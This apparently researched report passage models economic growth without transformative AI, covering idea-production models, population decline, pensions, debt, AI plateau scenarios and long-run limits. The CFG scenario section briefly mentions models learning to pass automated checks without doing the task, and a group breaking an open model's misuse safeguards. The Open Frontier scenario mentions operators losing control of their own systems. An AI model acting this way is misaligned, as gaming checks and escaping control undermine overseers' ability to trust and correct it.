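Jones sets λ to 0.75, σ to 1 and β to 2, which makes the multiplier 0.375. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, income per person eventually grows by 0.375 percent a year. American incomes have grown much faster than that because research effort has grown much faster than the population. Jones also credits rising education and better use of workers' talents. None of these trends can continue forever. The share of people doing research, for example, can't exceed 100 percent.

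### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The main evidence that β is well above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate that research achieves divided by the number of researchers. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

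An earlier version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), estimates that research productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year for chips, by about 5 percent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85 percent of the individual companies studied.

Progress could slow within every field while people kept growth going by inventing new ones. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues also looked at the American economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, research effort, measured as research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, had risen 23-fold. Research productivity had fallen 41-fold, so productivity growth had dropped by almost half. Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund later used the same method outside the United States and also found a decline, according to the blog Nintil.

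Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that constant percentage growth is an odd measure. After 25 doublings, a chip has over 30 million times as many transistors as one from the early 1970s, and the next doubling adds far more transistors than the first one did. Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate title might ask whether *exponential growth* is getting harder to achieve. But economic forecasts also use percentages, so percentage growth is the relevant measure for comparing their results with those forecasts.

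The cause of the decline is less certain. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* disputes that the decline is inherent in ideas. If bad funding rules or bureaucracy caused much of it, reforms could restore some of the lost productivity. But it would be surprising if such problems explained similar declines in fields as different as computer chips, maize and heart disease. Another essay, *Draft for comment*, argues that ideas becoming harder to find doesn't by itself imply stagnation. This is consistent with the theory, in which growth can continue as long as research effort grows fast enough. A shrinking population makes that much more difficult.

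### What happens if the population keeps shrinking

Jones calculates what happens if the population falls by the same percentage, η, every year. If g is today's growth rate of income per person and γ is the multiplier from above (0.375), then after t years:

income per person ÷ today's income = [1 + (g/(γη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(γ/λ)

The term e^(−ληt) shrinks towards zero, so income approaches a ceiling. If growth starts at 1 percent and the population falls by 1 percent a year, the ceiling is √(1 + 1/0.375), or about 1.9 times today's income. With a stable population and the same starting growth, income is √(1 + 0.02t) times today's, so it rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling.

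| Years from now | People, if the population falls 1 percent a year | Income per person, falling population | Income per person, stable population of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4.9 billion | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 2.9 billion | 1.55 | 1.73 |
| 200 | 1.1 billion | 1.75 | 2.24 |
| 500 | 54 million | 1.90 | 3.32 |
| 1,000 | 360,000 | 1.91 | 4.58 |

Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, after a book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. For the first century, the average person in the shrinking world is only slightly poorer than in the stable one. Total output differs much more. After 100 years the shrinking world produces about 57 percent of today's output, while the stable world produces 173 percent.

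The height of the ceiling depends on the assumptions. If λ is 1 and β is 3, which also fits the evidence from Bloom and colleagues, income levels off at 1.6 times today's level. In older theories, where ideas don't get harder to find, it levels off at 2.7 times today's level. If the population falls by only 0.5 percent a year, Jones's main assumptions give a ceiling of about 2.5 times today's income. Jones also notes that if people gradually lost knowledge, living standards would eventually fall.

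In a second version of the model, families choose how many children to have. Parents don't consider that their children's ideas will benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for all families together. A government could correct this, for example by subsidising children, and the population and living standards could then grow forever. But if it waits until productivity growth is below about 0.1 percent a year, the population dwindles even under the best policy, because by then an extra person adds too little to the stock of ideas to justify raising more children.

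With Jones's numbers, starting from productivity growth of 1 percent and a population that falls by 0.5 percent a year, that deadline is about 240 years away. The "best" policy also depends on how much weight to give people who will exist only under some policies, which is a disputed ethical question. Jones doesn't present either version as a forecast.

### When the world's population will peak

According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, there is an 80 percent chance that the world's population will peak this century. Ten years earlier, the UN put the chance at about 30 percent. The International Institute for Sustainable Development reports that the UN's central projection peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. A quarter of the world's people already live in countries whose populations have peaked.

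The peak could come much sooner. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026) covers an August paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who project a peak of 9 billion people in 2056. They estimate that world fertility may have fallen below the replacement level for the first time in 2026. That level is about 2.1 children per woman in countries where few people die young, and somewhat higher for the world as a whole. They found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stabilisation in any.

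Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, set out how unevenly the UN expects the change to fall:

| Country or region | Children per woman, 2020–2025 | Projected change in population, 2024–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.57 | +22 percent |
| Western Europe | 1.54 | −7 percent |
| China | 1.02 | −55 percent |
| South Korea | 0.72 | −57 percent |

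The US population grows in this projection mainly because the UN assumes high immigration, which current American policy makes less likely. The UN also expects fertility to recover in some countries later in the century, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see no sign of a recovery yet.

Some of the countries whose populations shrink fastest do a great deal of research. In Jones's model, economic growth depends on the combined population of all the countries that produce new ideas, since ideas spread across borders. That population could start falling well before the world's does, unless countries with growing populations do more research.

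The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in their book *After the Spike* (2025) that nothing will automatically stop population decline once it starts. They looked at 26 countries with good records where the average number of children women had over their lifetimes had fallen below 1.9. The average had not returned to a level that would keep the population stable in any of them. They also argue that depopulation would come too late to do much about climate change.

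If the whole world had America's current fertility, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the one before. With 30 years between generations, the population would eventually shrink by about 1 percent a year, the rate in Jones's example. So his example doesn't require fertility as low as China's or South Korea's.

### World output and pensions in 2100

Benzell and colleagues simulate how these changes affect the world economy. Their model groups more than 150 countries into 17 regions, where people work, save, retire and die, and governments tax workers to pay pensions. They ran it with the UN's 2017 population projections and again with those from 2024, which are 8.9 percent lower for 2100.

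World output in 2100 is 10 percent lower under the newer projections in the baseline, which assumes that automation continues at roughly its recent pace. Output grows by 1.8 percent a year between 2050 and 2100, instead of 2 percent. China's share of world output in 2100 falls from 25.6 to 14.9 percent, while America's rises from 11.2 to 14.4 percent. America's share would be 9.2 percent if the country admitted no more immigrants. If fertility everywhere follows the UN's low projection, which assumes half a child fewer per woman, world output is a third lower instead of 10 percent lower.

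Benzell and colleagues choose each region's productivity growth in advance, so in their results a smaller population reduces the number of workers without slowing the discovery of ideas. Output per worker grows by 2.1 percent a year under both sets of projections. If Jones is right that a smaller population also produces fewer ideas, the loss of output will be larger than they estimate, though the table above suggests that most of the extra loss would come after 2100.

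Ageing also puts pressure on pensions. US Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026) reports that people aged 65 and over now outnumber children aged 5 and under for the first time in recorded history. Most public pensions are pay-as-you-go, meaning that today's workers pay for today's retirees. The tax rate they need is roughly:

payroll tax rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (retirees ÷ workers)

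If four workers support each retiree and the average pension is 40 percent of the average wage, funding pensions requires a payroll tax of 10 percent. With two workers per retiree, it requires 20 percent. Benzell and colleagues project that the world's average payroll tax rate will rise from 13.1 percent in 2017 to 25.4 percent in 2100, and that China's will rise to 38.1 percent. Pensions would cost 11.9 percent of world output, up from 5.8 percent.

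Growth doesn't lower these rates, because the model assumes that pensions rise along with average income. But growth largely determines how much the taxes hurt workers. If wages rose by 2.1 percent a year from 2017 to 2100, as output per worker does in the model, they would end up 5.6 times as high, and workers would take home 4.8 times as much after the increase in payroll tax. If wages rose by only 50 percent over the period, workers would take home 29 percent more, and disputes between workers and retirees would probably be much more bitter.

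### What growth of 1.7 percent a year adds up to

Forecasts of economic growth in the United States seem modest. Karger and colleagues put the typical long-run forecast from government agencies and private forecasters at 1.7 percent a year. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, projects average growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036.

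These forecasts don't extend to 2100, but if the economy grew by 1.7 percent a year until then, it would be 1.017⁷⁴ ≈ 3.5 times its current size. At 2.5 percent, the median forecast in the survey of economists about AI, it would be 6.2 times as large. If the population grew by 22 percent, as the UN projects, economic growth of 1.7 percent a year would almost triple output per person, from roughly $90,000 to over $250,000 in today's prices.

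In Jones's model, even this requires a lot of research. Output per person would have to grow by about 1.4 percent a year, which requires the number of researchers to grow by 1.4/0.375, or about 3.8 percent a year. By 2100 the world would need about 16 times as many researchers as now. Research effort in the United States has grown by 4.3 percent a year since the 1930s, so the forecast would require growth close to that rate for another 74 years. The simple model leaves out investment in machines and buildings, which would reduce the number of researchers needed, but that number would still have to grow several times over.

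Tripling output per person would not by itself fix the government's finances. CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036. *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, from CRFB, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, reports that CBO projects debt of 175 percent of GDP in 2056. By then the government would spend 27.9 percent of GDP and raise 18.8 percent in revenue, leaving a deficit of 9.1 percent.

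A government can run deficits without increasing its debt relative to GDP if the economy grows fast enough:

largest deficit that keeps debt stable = debt ratio × n/(1 + n)

Here n is growth before subtracting inflation. CBO expects inflation to settle at around 2 percent, so real growth of 1.7 percent makes n about 3.7 percent. With debt at 175 percent of GDP, the largest deficit that keeps the debt ratio from rising is about 6.2 percent of GDP. The projected deficit is almost 3 points higher, so the government would have to raise taxes or cut spending by that much to stabilize the ratio. If growth were one point lower, the limit would be about 4.6 percent.

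Ageing could make this debt cheaper to service. Older people hold more savings, and in the baseline of Benzell and colleagues the return on capital falls from 5.9 percent in 2017 to 1.6 percent in 2100. Interest rates on government debt would probably fall too, although lenders might demand higher rates from a government whose debt kept rising.

### What it would take to avoid a slowdown

Fertility might recover, a larger share of people might become researchers, or AI might make each researcher more productive. The table below uses Jones's multiplier to show how large each change would have to be on its own. The last two rows are for a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year.

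| Change | To stop research effort from shrinking | To keep income per person growing 1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fertility | 2.1 children per woman | About 4.7 children per woman |
| More of the population in research | Share rises 1 percent a year, doubling every 70 years | Share rises 3.7 percent a year, doubling every 19 years |
| AI that makes researchers more productive | Output per researcher rises 1 percent a year | Output per researcher rises 3.7 percent a year, or 15-fold by 2100 |

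Returning to replacement fertility would take about a third more children per woman in the United States, twice as many in China and nearly three times as many in South Korea. That would keep the population from dwindling toward zero, but economic growth would still fade. Sustaining growth of 1 percent through births alone would take almost as many children per woman as the 1960 world average of 4.98.

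Groups that have many children could eventually reverse the decline even if most people's behaviour doesn't change. Jones mentions the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. If a group that makes up 0.1 percent of the population grew by 2 percent a year while everyone else shrank by 1 percent, it would be half the population after about 230 years. This works only if the group's children keep having large families, and groups have often had fewer children as they became richer. Jones also notes that the population could grow despite low fertility if medicine reduced the death rate to zero.

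Poorer countries could add many more researchers. UNESCO counted about 1,400 researchers per million people worldwide in 2018, compared with about 8,000 in South Korea. If the whole world reached South Korea's level, the number of researchers would rise almost sixfold, a gain that could not be repeated. Spread out over time, the increase could sustain income growth of 1 percent for about 48 years while the population shrank. If it happened all at once, the ceiling on income would rise from 1.9 to about 3.3 times today's level.

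Better education could also make each researcher more capable. Jones doubts that this can replace population growth indefinitely, because every child starts from scratch. Sixteen years of schooling can bring each generation to a high level of skill, but sustaining growth this way would require the same sixteen years to produce more skill in each successive generation. He knows of no evidence that this happens.

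AI is the most promising of the three, even if it never reaches AGI. To offset a population decline of 1 percent a year, AI would have to double researchers' productivity every 70 years, which is very slow by the standards of recent progress. In mathematics, AI has already done far more, resolving famous open problems in 2026 at about 16 times the previous record rate. A similar improvement in every field would be enough to sustain growth of 1 percent a year until 2100.

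Most research is harder to speed up than mathematics because it needs experiments, clinical trials or equipment. Trammell and Korinek point out that the effect of automated research on growth also depends on how well many lines of research can run in parallel. If the slowest part of research limits overall progress, AI that does half of the work can at most double the effective number of researchers. In a world with a shrinking population, that doubling would raise the ceiling on income from 1.9 to about 2.3 times today's level. A 15-fold increase in the effective number of researchers would require AI to do about 93 percent of all research work.

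If AI levelled off soon, it would therefore only postpone the slowdown, and growth might later depend on other sources of ideas, such as genetic enhancement or brain emulation. If AI instead kept taking over research until it did nearly all of it, the economy could avoid the slowdown, but by then the AI might well be transformative.

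## Scenarios for the coming decades if AI levels off or is stopped

Growth models show how incomes might develop over a century without transformative AI, but they do not cover the years in which investors, workers and governments would discover that AI had stopped improving. Researchers, governments and an AI company have written scenarios for those years. Most end around 2030, so projections beyond that involve more guesswork.

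### What scenarios are for

A scenario is a consistent story about how things might go. Planners write several to find out whether a policy would work in very different futures. For example, a government that wants to retrain office workers could check whether its plan makes sense both if AI replaces few of them and if it replaces most of them.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how its staff built a set of scenarios. In 2023 they picked five uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how widely people use it, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. In 2026 the office added a sixth uncertainty and rewrote the scenarios.

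AI progress slows in two of the five current scenarios. Nobody chose the scenarios for their likelihood, and the office gives no probabilities, so this doesn't mean a slowdown is 40 percent likely. Adding detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely. A scenario with five independent details, each 70 percent likely, has only a 17 percent chance of coming true in full.

Planners can also leave out the scenarios they find least relevant. Britain's health department adapted the set for its own use but kept only the three in which AI becomes very advanced, so the exercise couldn't test how the department's plans would fare if AI levelled off.

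### The fizzle

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), computer scientists Aaronson and Barak use the name "AI-Fizzle" for a future in which progress in AI soon stalls. In one version, making AI more capable and reliable takes so much more data and computation that people remain the better choice for most jobs. AI still replaces some workers and raises productivity, but AI that is worth far more than it costs always seems a couple of decades away, like nuclear fusion. They also compare AI to nuclear power, which many people think disappointed for political rather than technical reasons.

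LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle* entry defines an AI fizzle as a future in which AI's effect stays smaller than that of the industrial or computer revolution. By that definition, AI that changed society as much as computers did would not be a fizzle, though it might still not count as transformative AI.

The AI of 2026 is already more capable than the fizzle scenario suggests. Aaronson and Barak place machines that prove hard theorems in a different scenario, "Futurama", where AI is as important as the industrial revolution. Many of AI's proofs have been cheap, so cost isn't holding it back in mathematics. But AI that proves theorems won't necessarily transform the economy, and unreliability still limits its use in other fields, so its economic effects could still disappoint. Aaronson no longer expects them to. In September 2026 he wrote that the Singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence,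 "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed.

### The Plateau and its two endings

The "Plateau" scenario in *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, begins in mid-2025. In it, developers run out of good text to train on, and artificial data are expensive and help little. Reinforcement learning works only where a program can check the answers, and models often learn to pass the check without doing the task. A trade war makes American data centres more expensive, a recession looks almost certain, and investors stop paying for ever-larger models. By late 2026 progress has slowed sharply, and companies concentrate on small, cheap models that run on phones and laptops. In 2027 the leading company gambles on one last training run, using five times as much compute as any earlier public model.

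In the ending called "A bright winter", that run brings only modest gains. AI shares crash, and many start-ups close or turn to consulting, but the largest companies survive. Tens of millions of people keep using coding assistants, research tools and AI companions. Doctors learn to check AI diagnoses, and most people have time to adapt. Investors cautiously return during 2028.

In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival soon matches it and publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. In December 2027 a research group breaks the model's protections against misuse. Criminals then attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments, and protesters blame the whole industry. The United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and small businesses end up paying AI companies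 to protect them from AI-enabled attacks.

Most of the causes of a plateau in this scenario have not occurred. In 2026 the American economy kept growing, and investors kept paying for new data centres. Models learned unfamiliar games and proved famous conjectures during the months when CFG expected them to level off. CFG was right that programmers would use coding agents routinely and that AI would improve fastest where programs can check its work. The shortages CFG expected in 2026 did not cause a plateau, though one could still begin in 2027.

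### The OECD's two slow futures

In the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures for what AI will be able to do, all of which they consider plausible. In "Progress Stalls", AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025. They compare this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose greatly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because air resistance made flying faster impractical. In "Progress Slows", AI keeps improving but with smaller returns, as happened with the discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s.

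Either future could result from technical limits, falling investment, public caution or government policy. The paper says little about the effects on work and politics. It estimates the length of tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate in 2030, measured by how long they would take a human expert.

| Kind of task | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4 hours | 2 days |
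| Hard mathematics problems | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Using a computer to achieve a goal | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Navigating real websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour |

The paper used evidence up to October 2025, and AI passed some of these figures almost immediately. The Government Office for Science reports that by February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper, leading models could complete 12-hour programming tasks with a 50% success rate. By autumn, the task length had risen to about a working week. That is well over the two days in "Progress Slows" if those are working days, and close to two days if they are 24-hour days. Mathematicians had spent far more than 17 days on many of the problems that AI solved in 2026.

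A variant called "AI as a Narrow Tool" has matched later developments better. In it, AI becomes very good at mathematics and programming, but these skills don't carry over to other work, and it can't link tasks to reach a larger goal. AI's weak results on open-ended research fit this variant, but its success with unfamiliar games counts against it.

### The same AI in two British scenarios

Progress slows after 2028 in two of the British scenarios. In "Slow Burn", the causes are limited computing power, too little specialised data and the limits of current designs. In "Open Frontier", the cause is a conflict that disrupts the supply of chips. AI's capabilities in 2030 are almost identical in the two scenarios, but its effects are very different. The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5.

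| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | 1 | 1 |
| Access to leading models | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 |
| Replacement of workers | 1 | 3 |
| International cooperation | 3 | 2 |

In "Slow Burn", AI spreads about as fast as electricity did in the early twentieth century. Populist parties campaign against it, and companies hold back because they worry about reliability and legal liability. It replaces mostly junior jobs. In "Open Frontier", it spreads about as fast as the internet did, because companies can download good models and adapt them cheaply. Technology, finance and professional firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. The economy grows faster, but criminals and hostile states use the same models, and operators sometimes lose control of their own systems.

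AI markets fall in 2028 in both scenarios. In "Slow Burn", credit and business investment shrink and many start-ups fail, but Britain avoids a recession and the market mostly recovers by 2030.

"Slow Burn" replaced an earlier scenario, "AI Disappoints", because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. It still underestimates AI in one respect. Its capability score of 1 means that AI in 2030 cannot make breakthroughs by itself, but OpenAI's model needed very little human help with its mathematical results in October 2026. The scenario may still be right that AI will struggle with open-ended work and with remembering what it learns on the job.

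### Anthropic's mildest scenario

Progress doesn't have to halt for AI's economic effects to stay small. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, model three paths to 2030. In the mildest, "modest change", AI makes the American economy 1.6 percent larger than it would otherwise have been and raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. Most of the productivity effect comes from multiplying three numbers:

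gain ≈ share of tasks AI affects × how often people use it for them × gain each time

The paper puts the share of tasks at 14 percent, the frequency of use at 10 percent and the logarithmic increase in output at about 0.30 (about 35 percent more output) in mid-2026. Multiplying the three gives a gain of 0.4 percent. In the "Modest change" scenario, the share of tasks and the frequency of use both rise to 20 percent by 2030, and the gain becomes 1.2 percent. The full model, which also includes investment, research and unemployment, gives 1.6 percent.

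The same formula gives a rough estimate of a plateau's effect. If AI stopped improving but people eventually used it for every affected task, the productivity gain would be 0.14 × 1 × 0.30, or 4.2 percent. If the share of affected tasks also rose to 30 percent, the gain would be 9 percent. Spread over 20 years, that is 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. Existing AI could therefore raise productivity for a long time without transforming the economy.

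It is too early to tell whether the "modest change" scenario still holds. The three scenarios stay close together until after 2027, so today's small effects are consistent with all of them, including the one with growth reaching 15 percent a year. The model also leaves out politics, business cycles and financial crises, so it can't show what would happen if AI investment collapsed.

### Large effects without smarter machines

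AI might also stop becoming more intelligent and still take over most office work. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) imagines AI that stalls slightly below the level of a smart person but becomes reliable enough for most jobs. In the scenario, hiring for new knowledge work has fallen by more than two thirds by autumn 2026, and protesters are demanding job programmes or a basic income. By the end of 2027, young people are crowding into the trades and spending much of their day with AI friends.

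White-collar hiring has fallen in reality too, but by much less. AI has solved famous open problems but still makes confident mistakes about facts, whereas in the story reliability is almost solved by summer 2026 and hard, unfamiliar problems remain out of reach. If AI leveled off now, it would therefore replace fewer workers than the story suggests, because people would still have to check its output.

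### If progress stopped in December 2026

If the best models never became much more capable than they are now, most users would hardly notice at first. The Government Office for Science reports that about one in four firms in Britain uses AI, and that fewer than a third of their employees use it at work. Companies would spend years connecting AI to their records, training staff and deciding who is responsible for its mistakes. Developers would still make models cheaper and easier to use.

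Programmers would write less code themselves and spend more time deciding what to build and checking the result. Mathematicians could keep giving existing models new problems, though over time fewer easy ones would be left. Choosing questions and explaining proofs would remain largely human work.

In offices, the main difficulty might be a shortage of experienced staff in ten or twenty years. AI does many of the tasks that junior employees used to learn from, so firms have a reason to hire fewer beginners. If AI kept improving, it might eventually replace the senior staff as well, but if it leveled off, firms would still need experienced people to supervise it. Firms that kept training beginners would have an advantage.

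Politicians would find AI easier to regulate because it would no longer change every few months. But arguments over jobs, data centres and AI-written propaganda would continue. In "Slow Burn", hostile states use AI agents to talk to voters before elections.

Aaronson and Barak thought regulation would matter little if AI fizzled. That seems wrong if AI levels off at today's models, which are already useful to criminals and spies. The Government Office for Science cites Anthropic's 2025 report of a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Programs might gradually become harder to attack, because a model that never improved could find only a limited number of flaws in each one, and the program's owners could fix them. That would help large companies more than hospitals or small towns that rarely update their software.

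By the 2040s AI might seem as ordinary as workplace computers do now. But researchers would keep looking for new methods, and the office warns that a breakthrough after a long lull could surprise institutions.

### If AI investment collapsed

A plateau would probably cause a financial bust, because investors are paying for future models as well as current ones. If investment in AI chips and data centres, which is roughly $1 trillion a year, fell by half, world spending would drop directly by about 0.4 percent of world output. The drop would be a larger share of output in the United States, because so much of the construction is there. Households would also spend less as share prices fell, and lenders to AI companies would take losses.

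The Government Office for Science thinks a crash as bad as the one in 2008 is unlikely, partly because technology companies have often paid for their investment out of past profits. This reason is weaker now that rising investment is making the largest companies rely more on lenders and investors.

AI would remain in use after a bust. Existing data centres would still be worth running as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity and maintenance, and their new owners could charge less than the companies that built them. Lower prices might even speed up adoption. A bust would do more harm to research, including safety research, which loses funding in both British scenarios.

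### War over chips and economic collapse

War, economic collapse or an international agreement could stop AI development even if developers knew how to improve it. Nobody has good evidence about how long such a halt would last, so the lengths below are rough guesses based on history.

Taiwan makes over 90 percent of the most advanced chips. If a war closed its factories, the shortage could last five to ten years, because other countries would need many new factories to replace most of that output. TSMC, the largest Taiwanese chipmaker, announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024.

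AI would probably keep improving during that time, but more slowly. Developers would still have their existing chips, and better methods would let them do more with each one. If algorithms kept improving at their 2012–2023 rate, the same chips would achieve ten times as much after a little over two years. That rate might not hold, because researchers need chips to test new methods. Governments at war would also want AI for their armed forces and might take over much of the remaining chip supply.

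An economic collapse would hold back AI for about as long as investors stayed away. The earlier AI winters lasted roughly five to ten years. In the Great Depression, American output took about seven years to return to its 1929 level. CFG and the British office imagine a recovery within about two years, which is optimistic if the crash spreads to banks. Only a collapse that destroyed the chip industry and the universities could stop AI for generations.

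### A halt by agreement

A ban or pause on AI could last from months to decades. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain genetic engineering experiments and replaced it with safety rules within a year. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, but four countries outside it now have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union joined the 1975 ban on biological weapons and secretly kept making them.

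Aaronson and Barak considered a world in which almost anyone with a few billion dollars could build a dangerous superintelligence. They thought ordinary regulation would delay such a system by perhaps a few years, and that only a worldwide agreement with military enforcement might prevent it. Checking compliance would be hard even among friendly countries. In the most cooperative of the British scenarios, governments share safety standards but still suspect one another of breaking them.

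If governments agreed to ban further development, thousands of people would still know how to continue, whereas on a technical plateau nobody knows how to build a better system. Those people would also have the published papers, the code and probably the chips. Governments could shut down a company's servers, but they couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded. If the ban ended, developers could resume within months.

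Breaking the ban would also become cheaper if technology it didn't cover kept improving. Suppose training a forbidden system would cost $10 billion today. If chips kept improving at their recent rate, the cost would fall to about $1.4 billion in five years. If algorithms also kept improving at their earlier rate, it would fall to about $8 million, which many companies and some criminal groups could afford. A ban meant to last for decades would therefore have to restrict chips and research as well as large training runs.

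## The next centuries without transformative AI

A plateau, a war or a ban could delay transformative AI for decades. A future in which it never arrives spans centuries, and over that time even a small yearly chance of disaster or discovery adds up. Nobody can reliably extrapolate economic data that far, so writers on the subject mostly ask which kinds of future could last.

### Four long-run patterns

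Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and a "posthuman" condition. A society counts as posthuman if it meets any one of several conditions, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or a large share of people whose mental abilities are more than two standard deviations above today's human maximum. None of these requires AI.

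Bostrom suggests that unless scientific work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. If he is right, AGI will eventually arrive unless it is impossible or research effectively stops. He admits that the principle could fail, because a technology might be possible but too hard to reach in any amount of time, or people might never develop it.

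If AGI never comes, extinction has the fewest requirements of the four patterns, since one sufficiently bad disaster from another source would be enough. Recurrent collapse requires much more, because the whole world's civilisation would have to fall and recover without end, whereas every collapse on record has been local, with other societies carrying on. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill everyone. If each cycle had a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction or lasting success, the pattern would have only a 12 percent chance of continuing for 20 cycles.

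For a permanent plateau, something has to stop technology below the posthuman level. Bostrom considers three explanations and doubts them all:

- Physical laws might forbid a posthuman condition, but he knows of none that do.
- The technology might be too difficult. But a long series of feasible steps only causes delay, so some steps would have to be impossible to break into parts that engineers can test separately. This would have to be true of biotechnology and every other route as well as AI.
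- People might decide to stop. The decision would have to cover every country and last for tens of thousands of years, and the surveillance needed to enforce it might change human life enough to count as posthuman.

He doesn't consider a shortage of researchers. In Jones's model, progress fades as the population shrinks, without a physical barrier or a decision to stop. This requires fertility to stay low for centuries, which is also a strong assumption, but easier to believe than a worldwide ban lasting 10,000 years.

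### Why today's growth has to end

A plateau in living standards may seem pessimistic, but steady growth can't continue forever either. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years:

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

Even on a high estimate of its mass, our galaxy contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. The economy would therefore have to produce several times today's world output for every atom it could use. Slower growth would only postpone the problem, since at 1 percent a year the economy would reach the same size after about 16,000 years.

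Energy use runs into limits sooner. If it grew by 2.3 percent a year, it would rise about tenfold every century. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* calculates that at that rate, waste heat would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years, whatever the energy source.

The obvious reply is that value need not track matter. A better song takes no more atoms than a worse one, so people might keep getting richer without using more materials or energy. Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, grants that this is conceivable and works out what it would take:

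1. Suppose the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year.
2. A whole year of such seconds is then worth about 3 × 10⁷ times today's world output.
3. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and all of them had such a year, the total would be about 3 × 10⁷⁷ times today's output.
4. At 2 percent growth, the economy would reach that level in about 9,000 years. Another 1,200 years later, everyone's year would have to be about 20 billion times better still.

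This argument assumes that 2 percent growth means 2 percent more of whatever is valuable. Official growth figures don't measure that. Statisticians compare each year's output with the previous year's at the prices of the time, then chain the comparisons together. The resulting figures could in principle show 2 percent growth forever, even if nobody thought a later year was 10⁷⁰ times as good as the first. Karnofsky therefore gives a strong reason to think life can't keep improving at today's pace for 10,000 years, but a weaker reason to think measured growth can't continue.

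Karnofsky's limit of one world economy per atom also leaves room for centuries of growth. Three centuries at 2 percent a year would make the economy only about 380 times as large as it is now. He expects today's growth to end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion, meaning much faster growth that soon reaches its own limits. An economy that doubled every year, for example, would reach the limit on atoms within about 250 years. But he thinks an explosion would need technology that in effect copies minds, such as advanced AI or digital people. Without that, and without a collapse, growth would have to slow down, and Jones's model suggests that this could begin within decades.

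### The dangers that would remain

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. The term covers human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with people's | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
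| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

If the other risks are independent of one another, removing AI leaves:

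1 − (29/30)² × (49/50) × (999/1,000)³ × (9,999/10,000)² ≈ 8.7 percent

That is about 1 in 11, a little over half of Ord's total. More than half of this remainder comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories, which have the least evidence. Ord says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The blogger MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, suspects even this range is too narrow and finds it unclear whether the AI figure includes misuse of AI that works as intended.

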